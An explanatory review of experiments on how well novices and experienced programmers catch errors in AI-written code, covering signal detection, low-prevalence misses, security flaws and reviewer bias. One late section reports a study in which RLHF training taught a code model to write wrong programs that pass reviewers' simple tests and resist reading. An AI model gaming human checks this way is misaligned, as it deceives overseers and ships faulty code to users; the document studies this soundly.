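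| Someone who rejects half at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0 | 10 of 50 (20.0%) |

The suspicious novice catches as many errors as the expert, but also rejects half of the correct code. The novice has become stricter without getting better at telling good code from bad. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that counted only caught errors would give the two the same score, and so reward suspicion.

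Being stricter can still be sensible, depending on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold. A checker should reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from wrong code as from correct code, where

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes if the code is correct ÷ stakes if it is wrong)

The stakes for each kind of code, correct or wrong, are the difference in outcome between judging it rightly and wrongly. With 80 correct outputs, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, β is 4, so a slight doubt isn't enough to reject an output. If accepting a wrong refund function would do twenty times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, β falls to 0.2, and a slight doubt is enough. In that case the novice may be right to reject half the correct code, though asking an expert would usually be better.

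Knowledge can improve sensitivity itself. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a training session on the visible flaws in AI-generated images raised analysts' *d′* by 0.36, without a significant change in how readily they called an image AI-generated. A result from images is little guide to how much training would help with code, but it shows that people can learn to discriminate better instead of just becoming more suspicious. Readers of the refund function would benefit from learning how the contract counts days. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ability to notice the relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring AI successfully.

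### Why people miss rare errors more often

Even an expert's hit rate varies. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

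*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one. The shift was very large, at 1.80 standard deviations, but the true figure may be lower because small studies tended to report bigger shifts. People's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from other things, didn't change reliably.

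Reviewers may also miss errors because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images had a target, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. A reviewer who has stopped concentrating needs a different remedy, such as shorter sessions, from one whose threshold is too high.

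Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells, first when half the cells were abnormal and then when a fifth were. When told after each answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, although the experts changed less. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also failed to detect fake identity cards when the fakes were rare.

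Telling people the correct answer after each response made the effect larger. People who repeatedly learn that there was nothing to find come to expect nothing. When people got no feedback, Lyu and colleagues found little or no effect, but earlier experiments found one if people already knew that targets were rare.

A programmer using an AI coding tool is somewhere between these conditions. Nobody tells them after each output whether it was correct, but the code usually runs, and they may have read that the newest models solve nearly all ordinary tasks. Both could make them expect errors to be rare. Reading a function for several minutes is very different from glancing at a blood cell for two seconds, so the figures from these experiments may not apply to code.

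If the effect does apply, better models will reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, but by a smaller factor than they reduce errors overall. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, searchers who missed 7% of 500 targets would leave 35 undetected, while searchers who missed 30% of 10 targets would leave 3. Targets would be 50 times rarer, but missed targets only about 12 times rarer. A company that measured its reviewers' hit rate on code from an older, less reliable model would overestimate the share of errors they catch now.

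The shift can be rational. If only 1% of outputs are wrong and the stakes are equal, the formula for β gives 99, so a reviewer should need strong evidence before rejecting an output. The shift becomes a problem when missing an error does far more harm than a false alarm, or when errors are more common than the reviewer thinks.

Novices may be especially likely to underestimate how common errors are. Someone who catches 20% of errors will notice only 4 out of 20. If errors then seem rare and this person becomes less watchful, they will catch even fewer, and the tool will seem even more reliable. The experiments haven't tested this loop on code, but it follows if people decide how readily to suspect an error based on how many they notice.

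A similar problem could arise when someone switches to a harder task. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesions, found that a period of rare targets with feedback made people more reluctant to report targets afterwards. A programmer who has spent weeks accepting good small fixes might expect just as few errors in a large change to an old system, where agents still fail most of the time.

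### When distrust should carry over to another field

Whether Crichton was right that distrust should carry over depends on how strongly a source's reliability is correlated across subjects.

Suppose the insurance programmer believes that AI tools get 10% of outputs wrong on average, in both database code and refund rules, and that tools vary equally in each. He then learns that this tool gets 20% of database code wrong. A simple estimate of its error rate on refund rules is

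10% + *r* × (20% − 10%)

where *r* is the correlation between the tools' error rates in the two fields. If *r* is 0, the database errors say nothing about refunds and he should still expect 10%. If *r* is 0.5 he should expect 15%, and if *r* is 1 he should expect 20%. He should adjust less if he has seen only a few outputs, because a short run of errors may be bad luck.

Sharma and colleagues' tests in strange programming languages suggest that an agent's score on ordinary Python projects can be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. But the tests covered six agents with nearly equal Python scores, which is too few and too similar a group to measure how closely the two are correlated.

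The cause of an error is often a better guide. If a tool calls an outdated version of a database library, that is weak evidence of how it will calculate refunds. But if it double-counts premiums because its instructions didn't mention that a policy could have two claims, the programmer has learned that it fills gaps in its instructions with common assumptions. It could put 365 in the refund function for the same reason, so this error should make him more cautious about refunds. Zietsman makes a similar point about using one AI to review another. Models trained on similar data can miss the same errors, so the reviewer's approval may add little assurance.

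The programmer can also learn from the refund code itself, but only as far as he can judge it. Suppose he wants to know whether the tool gets 5% or 20% of outputs wrong, and he checks ten without noticing an error. If he catches 80% of errors, as he does in database code, that result is 3.8 times as likely at the lower error rate as at the higher one. If he catches only 20%, as in refund code, it is 1.4 times as likely. Ten apparently clean outputs should therefore raise his opinion of the tool's database code considerably, but hardly change his opinion of its refund code.

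## Experiments with non-programmers and beginners

The 20% and 80% hit rates in the earlier examples were invented, but several experiments have tested how well real non-programmers and beginners check an AI's work. The participants missed many errors, as the detection claim predicts, although marketing professionals also missed errors about marketing.

### Marketing professionals checking data analyses

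Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's data analyses. The participants all used marketing data at work at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

Ten people took the first survey. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for eight tasks, using 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. It then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only these explanations, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where they were wrong. They looked for flaws in the AI's approach rather than bugs in its code.

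| Task | Example of a flaw in the AI's answer | Knowledge that helps someone notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Add and test variables that help predict sales | Leaves out the delayed effect of marketing | Data science, marketing |
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Gives the size of its errors in a form that is hard to interpret | Data science, or just careful thought |
| Find the conditions that would maximise sales | Treats a competitor's online advertising as something the company can set | Marketing |
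| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Data science, or just careful thought |
| Explain why weeks with similar marketing had different sales | Says that outside factors matter but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | Data science, marketing |
| Find what makes sales grow over several weeks | Compares sales with conditions in the same week only | Data science |
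| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing |
| Estimate the effect of more promotions or discounts | Assumes each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Data science, marketing |

The researchers tried to make participants suspicious and attentive. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

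Even so, they caught no flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some that could have led to bad decisions. In the third task, for example, the AI looked for the best level of advertising and other conditions only within the range the company had already tried. None of the ten participants noticed that it hadn't considered spending more on advertising than ever before, an option that takes no data science to think of.

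Most of them also failed to notice that the AI had ignored the time of year when explaining peaks in sales, a basic consideration in marketing. Knowing the field was not enough for them to catch this error. Virk and Liu conclude that people found it hard to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. A marketing manager might mention Christmas at once if a colleague asked about high sales in December, but not think of it while trying to follow a paragraph about statistical methods.

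Participants were also better at noticing explicit mistakes than missing steps. None named the variables the AI should have added in the first task. They may not have known what steps to expect in a data analysis.

Of the flaws that participants found, 72% involved data science, 33% involved marketing and 41% required neither, with some flaws counted more than once. The analyses may have contained more data-science flaws, so these figures don't show that participants were better at finding them. Some flaws were matters of judgement, so a participant who didn't mention one may have seen it and thought it acceptable. Some objections were false alarms. One person thought the AI should use more of the data for testing its model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't give a false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate *d′* for this group.

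In a second survey, they asked 18 people to judge new answers from the same model, laid out as separate steps. For half the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives that the AI could have chosen. The clearer layout substantially helped people notice only one flaw, the AI's failure to test more than one price. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps without alternatives noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

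Only four of nine noticed the same flaw when they also saw the alternatives, perhaps because they had more technical text to read. But in four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Most of these flaws were unrelated to the alternatives, so the extra text may have made people think harder.

### Beginners reading AI-written code

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had finished one introductory programming course. The students first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read code that Code Llama, an early model, had written for the same problem, and predicted what that code would actually return. Half of the code was faulty, and the researchers had told the students that it might contain bugs.

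One function was supposed to spell each word backwards and then sort the results. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed each word again after sorting, so it returned "dog" and "cat". A comment in the code described the extra step.

Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the code, and they did worse on faulty code than on correct code. Part of that last difference comes from the test's design, because students who assume the code works can repeat the answers they gave for the description and will be right whenever the code is correct. Most students seem to have done this at some point, since 29 of the 32 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code worked.

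However, noticing that something is wrong is easier than predicting exactly what faulty code will return. Half of the students said they had seen code that looked wrong but couldn't work out its output, and ten of these 16 could say where the fault was. The 32.5% therefore probably understates how often they noticed errors.

Beginners can also mistake correct code for errors. Eighteen students were shown Python features they didn't know. One saw a function that called itself, which is a standard technique, and thought it was a mistake because it was "not how I write my code". Someone who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will reject a lot of good code, especially from models that write more like professionals than like students. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes how some teachers now plant bugs in AI-written code to give students practice.

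### Beginners writing and fixing programs with AI

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students who were new to programming write a short program with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and tracked their eye movements. The program had to read a series of numbers and report whether more of them were positive or negative.

Twenty students finished within the 35-minute limit, but nine had struggled. In an earlier study of the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students didn't finish, and they knew they had failed. Prather and colleagues thought most of the students who struggled with AI believed they understood more than they did, and called this an "illusion of competence". They judged this from what students said and did, and didn't test their understanding. One student claimed to use ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", but copied its code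 and then asked the researcher how a loop stops.

Another student accepted Copilot's suggestion to create several separate variables, guessed from the example in the instructions that there would always be four numbers, and wrote the whole program around that guess. It passed one of 25 automatic tests. The student learned about the error from the tests, so the high completion rate is weak evidence of how well these students could have checked the code on their own.

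The students who did well were better at ignoring bad suggestions. On average they accepted 25% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 34% for those who struggled. Prather and colleagues link this to "negative expertise", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for knowing what doesn't work. This fits the claim that experts catch errors novices miss, although the successful students also tended to have better grades and more confidence, which could have helped them in other ways.

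Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave a harder task to eight students who knew some machine learning but weren't experts. With help from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o mini model), they had to fix a script that trained a model to predict who had a high income. The researchers had set up three problems:

- The model could fit its training data too closely, so it did worse on new data.
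- The script didn't shuffle the data before splitting it into a training set and a test set, so the two sets differed.
- One income group was much smaller than the other, and the model predicted it badly.

None of these problems makes the code crash, so they are plausible errors. Two students solved all three problems, four solved two, and the other two solved or tried to solve one. The researchers scored each student's final model on data it hadn't been trained on, where 1 is a perfect score. The original script scored 0.16, and the best the researchers could reach was about 0.32. The students' scores ranged from 0 to 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse with ChatGPT's help.

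Students who had their own plan and asked specific questions generally did better than those who asked what was wrong and followed ChatGPT's suggestions. The first group was more likely to rely on ChatGPT too little, and the second to rely on it too much. But a wrong plan could also mislead students. One student asked for code to put all the data on a common scale, which this type of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT provided it without questioning the idea.

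### Which kind of experience helps

Before the task, Bo and colleagues gave the students five multiple-choice questions on machine learning and asked them to rate their own experience. The quiz scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the quality of the final models, but the self-ratings didn't predict model quality. With only eight people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99. If the result holds in larger groups, a short test would be better than self-rated experience for identifying who can supervise an AI's work.

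Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, compared different kinds of experience among 36 graduate students on a data science course for product managers. Some had studied computer science, and others came from fields such as journalism or music. In a first exercise, with about 15 minutes for each task, students with more technical experience did better than the others without AI. When students used Google's Gemini assistant, the difference was no longer statistically significant. AI may have helped the novices catch up, or the class may have been too small to show a remaining gap.

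Students then had about two weeks for each of four assignments and could use Gemini freely. Technical experience now predicted higher grades, though the result was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.041; the usual threshold is 0.05). Communication skills and experience with LLMs didn't predict grades. Every student could use Gemini, so the grades can't show whether AI widened or narrowed the gap between students with more and less technical experience.

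The students' records also show that a student can notice an error without knowing where to look for its cause. Gemini often didn't have access to the data's column names, so it made them up and the code crashed. One experienced student looked at the data, found that the real name began with a "#", and corrected it. A novice told Gemini not to use columns that didn't exist, got the same kind of error again, and eventually gave up.

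Even after a 90-minute demonstration, novice students asked the AI to explain code and errors or to criticise results in fewer than half of the cases where this might have helped. That figure is approximate because another AI model labelled the cases and was right about 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues suspect that the AI's long answers put students off.

These experienced students were the closest to an expert group in this section's experiments so far, but they were still students, and the researchers separated them from the novices by self-rated experience. Virk and Liu didn't test data scientists, and Zi and colleagues didn't test professional programmers. Their results show that novices miss many errors, but not how many of those errors experts would have caught. Experts may also have missed the errors that no participant noticed.

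*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who create software by describing what they want to an AI, and found that non-coders, novices and professionals had broadly similar views of the code's quality. This doesn't fit a simple story in which novices are impressed and experts are not, and it would be risky to assume that experts see much more. But similar opinions don't prove that the groups would catch the same errors.

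The models in these experiments are also old. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and the Gemini assistant of early 2025 made mistakes that current models probably make much less often, and coding agents can now look up column names. The experiments are a poor guide to how many errors novices encounter today. They are more useful as evidence about the users, because even with a better model, a beginner can still misunderstand how a loop stops and a marketing manager can still forget to consider holidays.

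### Whether novices learn to catch errors

Novices who use AI could become experts if they learned from the code it writes. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with the library. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a correct solution to both tasks if asked. Everyone could search the web. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

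The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group did worse at every level of programming experience, so years of coding didn't make up for the lost practice. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The gap was largest on questions that tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the AI group had less practice. The median programmer met three errors when working without AI and one when working with it. People can learn how Trio works from some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning if a programmer forgets "await", the keyword that makes the program wait for an operation to finish. Someone who pastes in working code never sees the warning, and may not notice if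 "await" is missing from code they review later.

This is the most direct evidence that relying on AI could leave novices less able to catch its errors, but it is limited. The researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, and the quiz had only 14 questions. People took it straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure what they would have learned over months of work. The quiz also didn't require anyone to review a solution that an AI had just written for them.

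How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Four others who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who learned most may have been stronger or more interested to begin with.

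Unlike many of the students in *The Widening Gap*, these programmers seemed to have some idea of what they had missed. Those who used AI rated their learning lower, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Knowing this could make them more careful with Trio code in future, even if they couldn't say what was wrong with it.

Other experiments show that AI doesn't always hinder learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it. Those who benefited were mainly people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help made later unaided work worse, mostly among those who had asked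 for solutions instead of hints.

Programmers who can't write a piece of code themselves have a strong reason to ask a model for the whole solution, so they may get the least practice at finding errors in the fields where they most need it. Better models could reduce that practice further, because people who paste in the models' code will see fewer errors to learn from.

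## Experiments with programmers, inside and outside what they know

Several experiments with programmers come close to testing the detection claim directly. Some compare programmers with more and less experience, and others set tasks in security, which many programmers know little about. In these experiments, more experienced programmers have a small advantage or none, and professionals miss many errors even in short pieces of code.

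### Who uses correct AI code

In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) measured how much AI-generated code 173 programmers used, rather than relying on the programmers' own reports. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to solve a JavaScript practice problem alone, such as finding the longest run of correctly matched brackets. They then saw ChatGPT's solution and could copy all, some or none of it. The researchers compared each person's final code with ChatGPT's, line by line and in general structure.

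Only seven people left their code unchanged after seeing ChatGPT's. The researchers measured expertise by combining six answers about each person's programming experience, knowledge of JavaScript and familiarity with the technique the problem required. People with more expertise used slightly less of ChatGPT's code, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.253).

The result can't show whether experts catch more errors, because all of ChatGPT's solutions were correct. Copying them was sensible for experts and novices alike. The study also had few very experienced participants, and half had been programming for three years or less.

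People used more of the code when it came with comments explaining it, whatever their expertise. The comparison ignored the comments themselves, so the increase wasn't just from copying them. Comments that encourage people to use correct code do no harm, but there is some evidence that comments can also make people more confident about code they have misjudged, which is a problem.

### Judging code that may be wrong

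Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a result breaks a stated condition. Some researchers want AI tools to write assertions so that programmers can review these short lines instead of a whole program. This works only if programmers can tell correct assertions from wrong ones.

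About two-thirds of the participants were professional developers, and most had one to ten years of experience. They read short functions, which they could assume were correct, and judged assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for those functions. Half of the assertions were wrong.

The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. This hit rate of 49.0% and false-alarm rate of 26.1% give a *d′* of about 0.6, lower than the 0.80 of the invented novice who caught 4 errors out of 20. If half of all assertions are wrong, 41% of those that these programmers accept are wrong. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether their judgement was right or not.

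One function takes two lists and returns the values they share, without repeats. Given (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4), it should return a single 1. The faulty assertion expects two 1s because 1 appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of the people who judged this assertion noticed the fault. Of those who judged a correct assertion for the same function, 92% accepted it.

The opposite happened with a bracket-matching function, where 82% of people rejected the faulty assertion but 82% also rejected the correct one. In both cases, the programmers could hardly tell correct assertions from faulty ones, which a test with only faulty assertions would not have shown. These were two of the most extreme results among 26 functions, and an average of only about 14 people judged each assertion.

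Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of LLMs made people more accurate. One likely reason is that the functions required no special knowledge. Anyone who could read Python could understand what the lists had in common. The hard part was following the logic through an awkward case.

People who rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. Taking longer may have helped them find the fault, but they may also have kept looking because they already suspected one. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They usually backed up a rejection with a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong 7 times out of 12.

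Plain-English comments on the assertions didn't improve accuracy, even when they were correct. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked seemed to lower accuracy, from 62.7% with no comment to 54.3%, although that difference might be chance. They raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, which was statistically significant. Similarly, a programmer might feel surer of the refund function after reading a comment that explains the cancellation date but doesn't mention leap years.

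### Complex code

Code can be too complex for a programmer who would normally understand it. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this with 385 people in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. Each participant reviewed a change to a program and decided whether to accept a suggested fix. The code was simple or complex, and the fix was right or wrong and labelled as written by a person or an AI.

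People accepted wrong fixes more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues had expected this because complex code is harder to keep in mind, and accepting a ready-made fix spares people that effort. A reviewer who can't follow all of the logic has to judge the fix partly by how plausible it looks, as a novice would.

This could be a particular problem with coding agents. Peng and colleagues found that agents fail at most large changes to big software systems, and these are probably among the hardest changes to review. If so, reviewers will tend to miss more errors in the work where agents make the most mistakes.

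### Whether reviewers are biased against AI

Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the AI label, which counts against the idea that reviewers criticise code merely because an AI wrote it.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested whether an author's seniority or use of AI affects how reviewers judge code. Each of 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Randomly assigned labels described the author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. The junior label lowered their ratings of the same code's quality, readability and security.

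Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) themselves used AI to write code, which may explain why the AI label didn't bother them. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Prejudice could therefore explain some complaints from people who avoid AI tools, but it is a weaker explanation for complaints from people who use them every day.

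Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI label, which was part of a short message about the change. The engineers also rated the code instead of reporting how many bugs they had found. Some left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one.

Labelling code as AI-generated can affect how people read it without changing their verdict. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years' experience reviewed four Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools were common, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

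The participants spent longer looking at passages with the AI label, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. They didn't read these passages more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Most (20 of 32) said they had judged all the code by the same criteria.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but chose not to count how many each person found, so their study doesn't show whether the extra time helped. A laboratory study by Tang and colleagues gives some reason to think it could. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants who knew that an AI had written the code searched and checked more and repaired it better, but found the work more demanding. The pieces of code were short, and people repairing code already know that something may be wrong with it.

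The label in the eye-tracking study included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their reviews. Some treated it as a list of requirements to check the code against. This can catch code that doesn't do what the user asked, but not code that leaves out something the user didn't know to ask for, such as the insurer's cancellation penalty.

More experienced reviewers don't seem to be warier of AI. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept unexplained changes from AI than from humans, but this reluctance did not vary reliably with their experience.

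### Security as an unfamiliar field

Security flaws are often plausible errors, because a program can work for every honest user and still let an attacker in. For example, a program that connects to a server should check the server's certificate, an electronic proof of identity. If the program accepts every certificate, the connection still works, but an attacker can pose as the server and read whatever the program sends. A good programmer who knows little about certificates will see only that the connection works.

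In the best-known early experiment on AI and security, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals five security tasks, with or without an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. People with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, note that participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and copy it. This is what the detection claim predicts, although these participants may have distrusted the output for reasons other than noticing errors.

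Other early experiments did not find that AI made code much less secure. Among 58 students who wrote a shopping list program in C, those with an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. In a study of 25 students and professionals, GitHub Copilot made no difference to security on easier problems and improved it on harder ones. Perry and colleagues' result may therefore have depended on their tasks or on the model, which is now very old.

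Overconfidence has also appeared with a newer model. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional Java developers; security knowledge was not required. Each developer completed one task with Copilot, which used GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to connect securely to a server, and the other was to let an application count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission.

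The developers' code worked more often when they used Copilot, but it wasn't significantly more secure. Many of them did not realise their finished code was insecure. Although the researchers had told the developers they would assess security, only two mentioned it in their prompts. When the researchers later tried prompts that asked for specific protections, Copilot fixed some but not all of the flaws.

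Developers who do know about security don't always use that knowledge. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them write code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them asked for security in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant risks. The marketing professionals who forgot about holidays while reading a data analysis may also have failed to use knowledge they had.

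Bappy and colleagues also compared engineers who had started their careers before AI coding tools, adopted them in mid-career or always worked with them. These groups did not differ reliably in how well they handled security, but with 15 people in total, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. The developers wrote a small website in Python where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. A third had no AI, a third used the free version of Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told all the developers to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working websites for five common weaknesses.

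| Weakness | What an attacker could do | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Recover users' passwords from a stolen database | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | Send commands to the database through a form | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in other users' browsers | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | Enter data that the program can't handle safely | 83% | 90% | 78% |
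| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser send requests the user didn't intend | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The percentages are the shares of websites that had each weakness. Developers with Gemini stored passwords more securely, but almost everyone, with or without AI, left their website open to cross-site request forgery. On average, the websites avoided 1.81 of the five weaknesses without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences between these averages were not statistically significant.

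One developer said they trusted Gemini's code despite being "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to know whether it was insecure. Other participants said they could spot weak points in the code from experience.

The scores don't support that confidence. Developers who reported some security experience avoided 1.95 weaknesses on average, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers also counted even a single course or a spare-time project as security experience, and someone may have taken a course on network security without ever learning about request forgery.

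A survey in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of AI editors that suggest a programmer's next change, may help explain this. Its results suggest that developers usually need both knowledge of security and practical experience to recognise a security flaw in real code. The developers were describing their own abilities, but their accounts fit the idea that checking code can take more than one kind of expertise.

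### When wrong programs pass a reviewer's tests

Training can make an AI's errors harder to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, rewards a model for answers people approve of. If people approve some wrong answers, the model may learn to produce more like them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which is small and old by current standards. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged programs the model had written before and after RLHF training. The students had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for each correct answer.

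| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of wrong programs that the students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students' hit rate therefore fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. They approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after its training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

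Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train the model on, so they rewarded it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. They chose this substitute because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The result of the two tests correlated with a person's verdict almost as strongly (0.59) as another person's verdict did (0.63).

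After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, while earlier ones typically failed the first. Similarly, the refund function with the fixed 365 would pass any number of tests on ordinary policies. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on tests that the programs could pass. Untidy code, like tidy code, can therefore hide errors, because reviewers stop trying to follow it.

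The experiment doesn't show that all training on human feedback has this effect. For programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, not for winning a person's approval. When they rewarded it for correct programs instead, its programs improved, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. A company that trains its models with thorough tests may avoid much of the problem, at least for code that such tests can check, but a complete set of tests is harder to write for an insurer's contracts.

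The students all had similar skills, so the experiment also can't show whether experts would have resisted better. An expert on a particular problem might know which unusual case to test, but anyone who writes only simple tests would be vulnerable regardless of experience.

People can also approve wrong answers because of how they are written. Wen and colleagues say that people approve flawed answers that are verbose. They cite research by Kabir and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on the forum Stack Overflow.

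### How much experience helps

Jost and colleagues found that with each extra standard deviation of programming experience, about five years, the odds of avoiding a weakness rose by 23% according to one of their figures and 43% according to another. The average website avoided about 2.05 of the five weaknesses. Five more years of experience would raise that to between about 2.3 and 2.5, so about half of the weaknesses would remain. These figures are for writing secure websites, with or without AI, and experience may not help as much, or may help more, in checking an AI's work.

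Experience made no reliable difference for the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment or for the engineers Bappy and colleagues watched. But years of experience are a poor measure of whether someone has the knowledge a piece of code requires. A person can program for twenty years without ever having to check a certificate. Self-rated experience can be just as misleading, as Bo and colleagues found with their students. Researchers who use either measure could easily miss a real advantage of expertise.

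The participants' similar abilities may also have hidden an advantage of expertise. All 86 people who judged assertions could read Python, and none of the tasks required knowledge that only some of them had. The gap between Python programmers with three and ten years' experience may be much smaller than the gap between either of them and a marketing manager, or between an insurance specialist and a programmer who has never read the contract.

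How people check code may matter as much as who they are. Before the extra training, the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment caught 70% of wrong programs; they had ten minutes and could run tests. Kaufman and Murali's mostly professional group caught 49% of wrong assertions in an online survey, spending about two minutes on each. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but a professional who glances at code won't necessarily catch more than a student who tests it.

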